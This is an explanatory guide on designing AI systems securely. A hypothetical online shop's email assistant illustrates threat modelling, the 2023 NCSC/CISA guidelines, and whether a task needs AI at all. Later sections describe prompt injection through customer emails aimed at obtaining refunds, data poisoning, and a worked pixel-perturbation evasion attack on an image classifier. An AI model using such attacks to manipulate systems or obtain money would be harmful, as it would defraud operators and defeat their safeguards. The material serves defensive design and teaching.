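# Secure design of AI systems: threat modelling and deciding whether to use AI

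## What is decided at the design stage of an AI system?

At the design stage, before building an AI system, developers decide what it will do, what it will have access to and which parts they will make themselves. An AI system is a whole product or service, including its model, data, software, tools and users. The model is the learned component that turns an input into a prediction, text or an action.

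Three design decisions matter most for the security of an AI system. Developers decide whether the task needs AI at all. They decide which threats to plan for and record the result in a threat model, a structured account of what is worth protecting, who or what could harm it, how, and what the developers will do about it. They also decide whether to train a model, adapt an existing one, or pay for access to one that somebody else runs. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* covers all three decisions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in November 2023 with 21 partner agencies.

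A hypothetical online shop receives 20,000 customer emails a month and sorts them into six queues. It is considering an AI assistant that would sort the emails, read order records, draft replies and issue refunds of up to $50. Mistakes in some of these jobs are much more serious than in others. An email in the wrong queue wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas a reply that contains another customer's address is a data breach.

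### What a model is, and what an attacker can reach

A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Training software repeatedly gives the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. To train a model for the sorting job, the shop would use old emails, each labelled with the queue it belonged in. A language model, which reads and writes text and is the kind used in chat assistants, learns first from an enormous body of general text.

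Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data chosen for a particular purpose, such as the shop's best past replies. When the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and it computes an output from whatever input it receives: the operator's standing instructions, the customer's email, and any documents that the system fetches and adds to the input, a technique known as retrieval.

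Attackers can target each of these stages. ASD's ACSC (2023), the Australian cyber security centre that co-published the guidelines, distinguishes direct access to a model, where an attacker obtains its weights, from indirect access, where an attacker queries it through an application. Either kind of access may let an attacker copy the model's behaviour or reconstruct training data. Attackers may also tamper with data, models or prompts, during training or afterwards.

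| Stage | What an attacker may reach | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The examples. Planting bad ones so that the model misbehaves is data poisoning | Old emails, all of them written by outsiders |
| Fine-tuning | The new examples, and the starting model before it arrives | Past replies, and a model downloaded from a stranger |
| Storage and loading | The weights, to steal or replace. A malicious file can run code on the machine that opens it | The server that holds the model |
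| Use | The inputs, instructions, fetched documents and logs | The inbox, order records and saved conversations |

The last row deserves the most attention in this case because anyone with an email address can send text that the assistant will read, whereas stealing the weights requires breaking into a system.

### The vocabulary of security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of definitions from its many publications, which do not always agree. Most definitions under *threat* describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through a system, by unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service. One less helpful definition makes a threat the likelihood of a harmful event, which is closer to the usual meaning of risk. Most definitions under *vulnerability*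 describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. *Threat Modeling*, a set of course slides from Montana State University, adds that a threat may be accidental and that it exists even where no vulnerability does.

In the shop, a customer who wants an undeserved refund is a threat, and an assistant that obeys instructions in customers' emails is a vulnerability that the customer could exploit.

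NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as typically a function of an event's adverse impact and its likelihood of occurrence. The simplest such function multiplies the two. Suppose ten emails a month try to trick the assistant into paying a $50 refund, and one in ten succeeds. The expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × $50, or $50 a month. If one of the senders then finds wording that works half the time and sends it 1,000 times, the expected loss from those emails is $25,000, even though the system hasn't changed. The likelihood of a successful attack can rise as an adversary learns, and capping each refund at $50 does not limit the number of refunds.

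A system's attack surface is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data, according to NIST's *attack surface* entry. The assistant's attack surface would include the inbox and the connections to the order records and the payment system.

A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that a request crossing one often needs a check of who sent it and whether they are allowed to make it, while data may need validation or may not be allowed across. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, students got stuck on the meaning of "trust", so the new edition of the textbook *Threat Modeling* shortens the term to "boundary".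 The same post points out that people use the word for a place, for the policy that should hold there, and for the mechanism that enforces the policy. It helps to keep these apart, because the shop can draw a line between the assistant and payments on a diagram and write "no refund above $50" beside it, but still have no code that enforces the limit.

Finally, least privilege means giving each user or component only the access its task requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry describes this as the minimum necessary. For example, an assistant that only sorts emails should not have a key to the payment system.

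### Why ordinary software security is necessary but not enough

None of this vocabulary is specific to AI, and most ordinary defences also apply to AI systems. A thief with an administrator's password can empty the order database without knowing anything about AI models. ASD's ACSC's *Overview*, the October 2023 edition of the agencies' general guidance on secure software, states that fundamental security practices still apply to AI systems and models, though some need modification.

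The modifications follow from the fact that, as NCSC and its partners write, "training data defines system behaviour". Anyone who can write to the training data can therefore influence what the system does without changing its code, and a reviewer who reads the code will find nothing wrong.

The reviewer cannot turn to the model's weights either. When an ordinary program issues a refund it should have refused, a developer can trace the payment to a faulty condition, correct it and test the correction. In their secure software guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners complain that manufacturers patch one flaw and leave similar ones elsewhere in the product. They want manufacturers to remove the whole class of flaw, for example by using parameterised queries, which pass a user's text to a database so that the database never treats it as a command. A large model has no equivalent place to make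 the repair. Retraining it or filtering its inputs may stop the email that caused the problem but leave an unknown number of differently worded emails that would cause it again. This is one reason why the 2023 guidelines mention the possible benefits of simpler, more transparent models.

A language model receives a shop's instructions and a customer's email as one run of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which words carry authority. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Harmless edits can also cause problems, since a supplier's upgrade or a reworded instruction can invalidate earlier test results. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that changes to data, models or prompts can all alter a system's behaviour, and they advise developers to treat major updates like new versions and test them accordingly.

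If a model's behaviour cannot be guaranteed from within, the system must rely more on ordinary defences outside the model. Where AI components trigger actions, the guidelines call for restrictions on the possible actions, with fail-safes that may contain no AI. For example, a few lines of code in the shop's payment software can reject any refund above $50, whatever the model outputs.

### The design chapter of the 2023 guidelines

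The guidelines cover four phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They define AI as machine learning only, which excludes systems of hand-written rules. CISA stressed at the launch that they apply to all types of AI system, not only the most advanced models.

The design chapter has four items. Under "Raise staff awareness of threats and risks", senior leaders should understand the threats, data scientists and developers should keep up with how AI systems fail, and users should receive guidance. Under "Model the threats to your system", developers should assess what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if an AI component were attacked or behaved unexpectedly. Including unexpected behaviour is important because it extends threat modelling to malfunctions, while security teams traditionally use it only for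 attacks. Developers should also document their decisions and allow for the possibility that some threats will grow as AI systems become more attractive targets.

The third item, "Design your system for security as well as functionality and performance", contains both of the other decisions. Its first requirement is "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI." Once developers have settled that, they make choices specific to AI, including where to get the model. The guidelines list the options as training a new model, using an existing one with or without fine-tuning, and reaching one through an external API (a programming interface to a model on somebody else's computers). A team that works with an outside provider should examine that provider's security. If the team imports a model, it should scan the model and run it in isolation, treating the weights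 as "untrusted third-party code". If it calls an external API, it should control what data leaves the organisation, for instance by making users confirm before they send something sensitive.

The last item, "Consider security benefits and trade-offs when selecting your AI model", says developers should weigh the model's complexity, its fit to the task, how well people can interpret its outputs, the quality and sensitivity of its training data, and the origin of its components. The threat model should inform the choice, and developers should revisit that choice as research advances and threats change.

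The requirement to be confident in choosing AI is a weak point. It is one sentence long and gives no test, threshold or list of alternatives, so a team that has already made up its mind can meet it by feeling sure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), from six of the same agencies, is a little more concrete about agents, which are systems where a model chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human approval. It advises organisations to consider a full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including reducing or abolishing low-value processes.

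Agencies from 18 countries, including every member of the G7, endorsed the 2023 guidelines, according to ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security*. Guidelines that many countries must agree on tend to be worded generally, and TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* reported fears among security professionals that the document did too little to protect developers or users. The guidelines are voluntary, and later standards and laws go further.

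### Secure by design, and who carries the responsibility

The guidelines extend an older campaign, "secure by design", to AI. ASD's ACSC and its partners define a secure-by-design product as one that its manufacturer builds to protect reasonably against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. "Secure by default", the part of this that customers notice, means that the product is safe out of the box, at no extra charge, and warns customers when they depart from the safe settings. The campaign's three principles are that manufacturers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be radically open about how secure their products are, and put senior executives in charge of security.

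The argument for placing the burden on manufacturers is that they can remove the root cause of a vulnerability once, for every customer. Software companies have tended to ship first and patch later, which leaves each customer to install the fixes at its own expense, with IT staff who are often overloaded. The agencies accept that shifting the burden may raise development costs and that smaller firms may struggle, but they expect lower maintenance and patching costs in the long run. Microsoft similarly calls security at the design stage "much cheaper and less risky" than adding it afterwards, but gives no figures.

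The case is stronger for AI because customers can see even less of what they are buying. NCSC and its partners observe that users of AI components typically lack the visibility or expertise to evaluate the risks. Providers should therefore build in protections where they can. Otherwise, they should tell users further down the supply chain what risks they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

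A "provider" is any body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The shop would therefore be a provider to its customers even if it bought every part of the assistant. It would also be a user in relation to the company that supplied the model. If the assistant leaked an address, the shop could not pass responsibility to the supplier, but it could reasonably expect the supplier to have disclosed the failures the model is prone to.

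How far manufacturers accept all this has depended largely on persuasion. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the campaign at CISA, announced their departure in April 2025 (Livesay, 2025, *CISA loses secure by design leaders among voluntary departures*). The agency's acting director told CyberScoop that it remained committed to the principles. Lord and Zabierek had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge, and they have now founded their own organisation to continue the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

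### How the three decisions constrain one another

A list of decisions suggests that a team can take them in order and tick them off. The shop would soon find otherwise.

If the shop only wants emails sorted, it could train a small model on its own labelled emails, and the worst a hostile email could directly do is land in the wrong queue. If it also wants replies drafted, it needs a language model, which it cannot realistically train from scratch. It can use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, or an open-weight model, whose weights it can download and run itself. A hosted model sends customers' emails and order details outside the shop. An open-weight model lets the shop keep that data in-house, but the shop must then maintain the servers and vet the model file it downloads.

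Later design decisions can also reopen earlier ones. Suppose the shop's threat model rules out sending order records to another company, and the shop has nobody who could run a model in-house. It then has no acceptable source for the reply-writing assistant and has to decide again whether to use AI, this time for a smaller task.

Letting the assistant issue refunds makes it an agent, and an attacker can now get money through a successful prompt injection. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC has urged isolation from other systems, human oversight and tight access controls for agents. The shop could have a member of staff approve every refund. That would remove much of the danger, but also much of the labour saving that was the reason for automating refunds, so the security measure changes the decision about whether to automate them.

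It makes sense, then, to work through the design more than once, making a rough threat model for each version of the task before committing to a supplier. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that co-wrote the 2026 guidance on agents, similarly summarises its advice as deploying in increments and continually reassessing against threat models as they change. For the shop, that could mean starting with sorting, adding drafts later, and adding refunds only if the drafts go well. The first pass could also show that a few written rules sort the emails well enough, in which case the shop would not need to choose a model or plan for prompt injection.

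## When does a problem need AI at all?

A team can replace a general feeling of confidence in AI with five questions, which draw on engineering practice and on research into systems that failed. The first are the cheapest to answer:

1. Can the organisation drop the process, or shrink it?
2. Can somebody write down the rule that gives the right answer?
3. Does the available data predict the answer?
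4. Will people notice the system's errors, and can they undo them?
5. Does the gain over the best simpler option exceed the added cost and risk?

If the answer to the first or second question is yes, the team can usually do without AI. A no to the third or fourth is a reason to shrink the task or leave it to people. The fifth question has to be answered with numbers, and teams should compare the model with the next best option, though they often compare it with doing nothing.

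Suppose a third of the shop's emails are from customers asking where their parcel is. A tracking link on the order page could prevent most of these emails, and a contact form with a menu of topics would let customers do much of the sorting themselves. Both changes fit the advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners to consider cutting low-value processes, which may carry less risk than using an agent. The shop should still check who relies on the process, because a customer who can't use the form needs another way to reach a person.

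To answer the second question, the shop could give two members of staff the same written rule and the same 50 emails. If they agree on nearly all the emails, ordinary code can probably apply the rule too. "Refund the customer if the courier has marked the parcel as lost and the price was under $50" would pass this test, but "Send angry customers to a manager" would fail unless someone can define "angry".

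### The alternatives

Between doing nothing and deploying an agent there are several options, and a system can mix them.

| Option | In the shop | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No process | A tracking page replaces "where is my parcel?" emails | The work exists because of a gap elsewhere | Some customers may lose a service they need |
| Fixed rules | Sender, order status and keywords pick the queue | Cases are few and stable | Unusual wording slips through, and long lists of rules become hard to maintain |
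| A simple statistical model | Word counts from old labelled emails predict the queue | There are many labelled examples and one narrow answer | It needs clean data and monitoring |
| A language model in a fixed workflow | Code passes each email to the model and accepts only one of six queue names | People phrase the same request in many ways | Hostile text can change the answer |
| An agent | The model decides whether to look up an order, reply or pay a refund | The steps differ too much to list in advance | Hostile text can change the actions as well |
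| AI-written code, with no model in use | A coding assistant drafts sorting rules, which a developer reviews, tests and runs | The rule is tedious to write but possible to check | Reviewers can miss mistakes |

The last option is easy to overlook because it uses AI heavily during development but produces an ordinary program. The coding assistant might read 500 old emails and propose 80 rules. Once a developer has approved them, the same email always gets the same result, no customer data goes to a model provider in normal use, and there is no model that a customer could manipulate by email. The shop would still have to protect the old emails during development and review the code properly.

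In a workflow, unlike in an agent, a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps, and the model carries out one of them. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It is hard to describe an assistant that reads customers' addresses and pays out money as low-risk and non-sensitive.

### The case for starting simple

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, gives engineers this first rule: "Don't be afraid to launch a product without machine learning." For example, an app shop can rank apps by number of installs, and a spam filter can block publishers that have sent spam before. The guide estimates that if machine learning would improve a product by 100%, a simple rule will improve it by 50%. It offers no data for this figure, which is best read as an experienced engineer's guess.

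The second rule is to measure the existing system before designing one that uses machine learning. If the shop doesn't know how many emails its staff misroute today, it can't tell whether a model has helped. Even after a team has chosen machine learning, Zinkevich recommends a simple first model, because most early problems come from the surrounding software. For instance, some examples may never reach training, or the inputs the model receives in use may differ from those it was trained on. Such faults are easier to find when the model's output is a plain probability.

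The same guide recommends simplicity only up to a point, because a complex set of hand-written rules becomes unmaintainable. Once a team has data and a clear aim, a learned model is easier to update. The shop's first 20 keyword rules may work well for little effort, but by the 300th, staff will struggle to remember why an email that mentions both "voucher" and "broken" goes to accounts.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read, because an explanation added afterwards to an opaque model may misdescribe what it computes. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites her work on COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants in the US. Even experts could not understand its models well, and defendants could not correct the criminal-history data that went into their scores.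 The paper also reports that the credit-scoring company FICO kept its simpler regression models after finding that complex ones performed only slightly better.

### Does the data predict the answer?

Sorting an email relies on what the email says, so a second person can check the answer in seconds. Forecasting which customers will abuse the refund policy next year is harder to check, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened and that the shop may never record. Much of the evidence against using AI concerns forecasts about people.

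In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested such forecasts through an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main carer had been laid off or taken part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the remaining families, whose results the organisers held back.

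The organisers scored the entries with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the training average for everyone)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average score 0. Of 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many entries did worse than a regression that almost matched the winners with only four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

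The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were large for the families who experienced the event, so a council looking for households at risk of eviction would have got the worst predictions for the households it wanted to find. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* explains that the scores for these yes-or-no outcomes are also hard to compare, because eviction occurred in 6% of the families in the training data and job training in 23%.

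Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared the court software COMPAS with untrained people. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), online workers read short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants, each containing seven facts, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS, with 137 variables, was right 65.2% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions roughly matched COMPAS.

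Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. The original participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and 48% of the defendants had reoffended. The researchers then tested participants with and without feedback on a second dataset, in which only 11% of defendants had committed a violent offence. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without it 60%.

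Predicting "no" for every defendant would score the same 89%, so Lin and colleagues also checked how well each method ranked people by risk. In one dataset with detailed descriptions, the half of the defendants whom participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The existing risk tool's riskiest half contained 74%. The figure was 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because in both a simple formula did at least as well as the commercial tool. In the second, it also clearly beat unaided people.

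### Have newer models changed the picture?

The Fragile Families Challenge closed in August 2017, and COMPAS dates from 1998. Methods have improved enormously since then, but recent attempts to predict individual lives have had similar results. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes an experiment with thousands of models for each of hundreds of life outcomes. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the winning methods improved little on an extremely simple benchmark.

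In *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. They could use a survey or records covering the full population, and their methods ranged from logistic regression to a large language model. The advanced methods did not beat the classical ones. The best F1 scores were 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the population records. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses births or predicts births that don't happen.

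The researchers simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that even an ideal forecast would reach only about 0.86 to 0.94 with the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 with the records. Part of the shortfall is therefore due to chance, which no model can remove, but better data or methods might reduce the rest. Similarly, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that the Fragile Families results show only that predictions from the data people usually have are likely to be poor, which doesn't prove that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

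Newer models called *tabular foundation models*, which are trained on many tables before being applied to the user's own, do better on some other tabular data. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 about how much lenders then lose. A lender would still need to work out what the improvement is worth, since a model can be consistently better by only a small margin.

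New kinds of data may matter as much as new algorithms. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. It is unclear whether this would hold for today's pupils.

So nobody can answer the third question by citing how capable models have become in general. Salganik and colleagues recommend checking whether the achievable accuracy is enough for the intended use, whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert on the task, and whether the improvement justifies the cost. If the shop wants to forecast refund abuse, it can hold back last year's results, predict them with a formula that uses two or three variables, and see whether anything else predicts them better.

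### Can people catch and undo the errors?

A learned system can get worse without failing outright. Zinkevich describes a system at Google Play that kept working reasonably well even though one of its tables was six months out of date. Refreshing the table raised the install rate by 2%. The shop's email sorter could get worse in a similar way if it had learned only from emails about clothes and the shop started selling furniture.

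Whoever opens a misrouted email can notice the mistake and move it to the right queue with one click, but nobody can take back a reply that discloses an address. For agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval where errors would have serious consequences. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. On this test, the shop could automate sorting fairly comfortably and let a model draft replies for staff to read. Automatic refunds are harder to justify, because money is difficult to recover and a successful fraud may look like an ordinary claim.

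Organisations have often skipped this question, along with the more basic one of whether the product works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues selected 283 incidents from a database of more than 800. In each, between 2012 and 2021, a supposedly AI or data-driven product had caused harm by failing. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims. They object that debates about fairness, trust and misuse tend to assume the product works. If it doesn't, there are no benefits to weigh against its harms.

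One case began with cheating in English exams taken by international students in the UK. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Casting suspicion on 97% of tests should have prompted somebody to examine the tool, but the Home Office lacked the expertise to check the results and began cancelling visas anyway. Experts later estimated the error rate at anywhere from 1% to 30%. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

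Idaho built a formula to limit disability assistance after discarding two-thirds of its historical records because of errors. The officials who heard appeals felt they lacked the authority and the expertise to question the formula's results. Replacing a model with fixed rules would not by itself have solved either problem. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some of the automated benefit systems they discuss did not use machine learning.

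The researchers chose cases that had failed, so their collection shows kinds of failure but not how common failure is. Some examples are also dated. In one, a language model in Google's search engine took a list of things *not* to do during a seizure and presented it as advice, but current models handle negation far better. Buyers still have reason to demand evidence that a product works, and they can get it by testing the product on their own cases before signing.

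### The case against predicting people

Wang and colleagues object to a narrower category of system, which they call predictive optimisation. These systems use machine learning to predict an individual's future, then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, a hiring tool and a child-protection screening tool. They raise seven objections. The middle column of the table gives their cases, and the last column applies each objection to an imagined score for refund abuse.

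| Objection | Case | The shop's refund-abuse score |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move, which extra support won't prevent | Refusing refunds may drive away honest customers |
| The measured target may differ from the real aim | Optum's ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need | Many refunds may mean many faulty products |
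| Training data may not match the place of use | A pretrial tool led to excessive detention in places with far less violent reoffending than its training data | New product lines attract different customers |
| Outcomes may resist prediction | Epic's sepsis tool performed much worse in an outside study than Epic had claimed | Most customers have only a few orders on record |
| Errors may fall unequally on groups | When groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give them equal false-positive rates | Areas with unreliable couriers produce more claims |
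| Proper appeals reduce the savings | A Dutch welfare-fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had little recourse | Staff must review every disputed refusal |
| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have weakened patients' incentive to protect their kidneys | Abusers open new accounts |

A score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome. The figures for sepsis are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83, and the outside study measured 0.63.

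Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in each of the eight systems. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers justify them, and provide 27 questions for developers to answer. The evidence is strongest for COMPAS and the child-protection tool. For the other six systems, most of it is partial or circumstantial, which the researchers attribute to company secrecy and a lack of published studies. Shifting the burden of proof to developers seems reasonable on that evidence, but a general conclusion that these systems can't work would go too far.

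Johnson and Zhang, whose argument Wang and colleagues discuss, defend prediction by comparing it with the categories that governments write by hand. Officials rarely state the aims of these categories precisely or test whether they work. The categories divide continuous quantities such as income into crude bands, and organised interest groups lobby for categories of their own. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a forecast. For example, somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather.

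Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem so simple. For example, setting a high bail because a defendant is predicted to offend may itself make an offence more likely. They also argue that officials could test hand-written categories, and that simple numerical formulas can match machine learning on a range of tasks. For scarce places or grants, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Officials who used one would at least be acknowledging that nobody can predict the best candidates.

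The disagreement narrows if both sides compare whole decision processes. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) summarises a proposal to treat introducing a predictive system as a policy change and to evaluate it against the decisions officials would make without it. A score with an AUC of 0.7 might then clearly improve on the decisions of tired officials in one office and be worse than a simple checklist in another.

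Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the shop's email sorter, because the sorter doesn't forecast anyone's behaviour. It clearly applies to the refund-abuse score, although the stakes are lower than in a court. Wang and colleagues consider low-stakes predictions, such as which customers might like a travel offer, much less objectionable.

### What refusing AI costs

The case for AI is strongest for reading and writing tasks, where current models do many things that rules cannot. A customer may complain about a late parcel by writing, "Still nothing, and the party's on Friday." A rule that searches for "parcel", "late" or "delivery" will miss this message, but a language model will usually interpret such messages correctly, in dozens of languages and despite spelling mistakes. The cost of each answer has also fallen quickly.

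In older engineering advice, Zinkevich tells teams to hold off on machine learning until they have data, which made sense when every team had to train its own model. That advice is weaker now that a language model can sort emails on the first day from a written description of the six queues. The shop still needs labelled emails to check the results, but a few hundred may be enough for a first test, whereas training a model from scratch could take many thousands.

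AI has also improved the simple options. A coding assistant can write, test and document rules that would once have been too tedious to maintain, so teams can probably manage larger rulebooks than before. A team that rejected rules a few years ago has as much reason to reconsider as one that rejected models.

Leaving a job to people has drawbacks that are easy to overlook because organisations are used to them. Staff also misroute emails, and customers wait while they catch up. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, unaided people consistently overestimated the risk of reoffending in the datasets where it was less common, even though the researchers had told them the true rates. Refusing a prediction tool in such a setting could lead to more unnecessary detention. An outright ban may also lead bored staff to secretly paste customers' emails into a chatbot of their own choosing.

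An organisation can have sound reasons not to use a language model for a particular job, including the model's exposure to prompt injection. But it should examine that decision as carefully as a decision to buy one, and be able to say what will do the job instead and how well.

### What the model is worth to the shop

In the shop, fixed rules send 88% of the 20,000 monthly emails to the right queue, and a model in a fixed workflow sends 96%. Each misrouted email costs about $3 in staff time. All figures in this example are illustrative.

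Monthly saving = emails × (model accuracy − rule accuracy) × cost per error

= 20,000 × (0.96 − 0.88) × $3 = $4,800

The rules misroute 2,400 emails a month and the model misroutes 800, so the model prevents 1,600 errors. The shop must subtract every cost the model adds over the rules from the $4,800 this saves.

| Added cost | Assumption | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Fees or servers | $200 |
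| Building and connecting it | $18,000 spread over two years | $750 |
| Maintenance and retesting | 15 hours at $60 | $900 |
| Checking 500 emails by hand | One minute each at $30 an hour | $250 |
| Unusually harmful errors | 10 urgent emails that the rules would have caught, at $60 each | $600 |
| Security and privacy incidents | A 1% chance of a $30,000 loss | $300 |
| Total | | $3,000 |

The model now saves $1,800 a month. Its running fee is among the smallest items, so a free model would increase the saving by only $200. The security figure is the least reliable, because the 1% chance is a guess and attackers can learn. If the true chance were 7%, the expected loss would rise to $2,100 and the saving would fall to zero.

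The comparison also depends on how much effort has gone into improving the rules. If two days' work with a coding assistant raised their accuracy to 92%, the model would prevent only 800 errors, worth $2,400, and would lose the shop $600 a month. Because the model adds $3,000 in costs, it has to beat the rules by at least five percentage points to pay for itself. At a tenth of the email volume, the original eight-point advantage would be worth only $480, less than the building cost.

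Small tests can mislead at this scale. If the 96% comes from a random sample of 500 emails, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points either way, or roughly $1,000 a month. The shop should test both methods on the same recent emails and separately count errors that would do serious harm, such as misplacing a report that a phone charger has caught fire, because the $3 average also includes minor errors, such as misplacing a question about sizes.

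A mixture may work better than either method alone. Suppose the rules can confidently sort 14,000 of the emails with 140 errors, and the model makes 700 errors on the remaining 6,000. The total of 840 errors is close to the 800 the model makes alone, but 70% of the emails never reach the model. That reduces the fees and, if an outside company runs the model, the amount of customer data that leaves the shop.

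A similar division of labour works for refunds. Code can look up the courier's record, the price and the customer's previous refunds, and apply a written policy to them. The language model only has to extract the order number and the complaint from the email. Where the policy depends on something the shop can't look up, such as whether a mug arrived broken, a member of staff can ask for a photograph and decide.

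## Which attacks are specific to AI systems?

Attacks specific to AI exploit how a model learns from data or responds to input, and they can succeed even if the surrounding software works as intended. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of the field, separates predictive AI, such as the shop's email sorter, from generative AI, such as an assistant that writes replies. It classifies attacks on both by the stage attacked and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. It leaves out ordinary attacks on software and failures that involve no attacker, so a threat model also has to cover those.

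An attack can take place during training or use. The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce the output the attacker wants (an attack on *integrity*), or to extract private information. With generative systems, another possible goal is *misuse*, which means getting around the owner's restrictions, for instance to make the shop's assistant write scam letters.

An attacker's access is what they can change or query: the training data and its labels, the model, the source code, the inputs, or the documents that a generative system fetches. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. White-box attacks are mainly useful for testing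 a system against the worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Given a model f, an input x and a wrong answer t, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

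Suppose the shop uses a simple model to judge from photographs whether a mug arrived broken. The model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results, and a total above zero means "broken". A photograph of an intact mug scores −0.5. A fraudster brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by the same amount. Nobody looking at the photograph would notice the difference, but together the changes raise the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to 0.5, so the model classifies the mug as broken.

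Real image models are far more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate the *gradient*, which shows how strongly and in which direction each pixel affects the output. An attacker without the weights can estimate these effects by sending variations of the image and comparing the answers. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also build a substitute model, find an image that fools it, and try that image on the target, because different models often make the same mistakes. Text is harder to alter subtly, since a word can't change by 1% and the message still has to make sense.

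### Data poisoning

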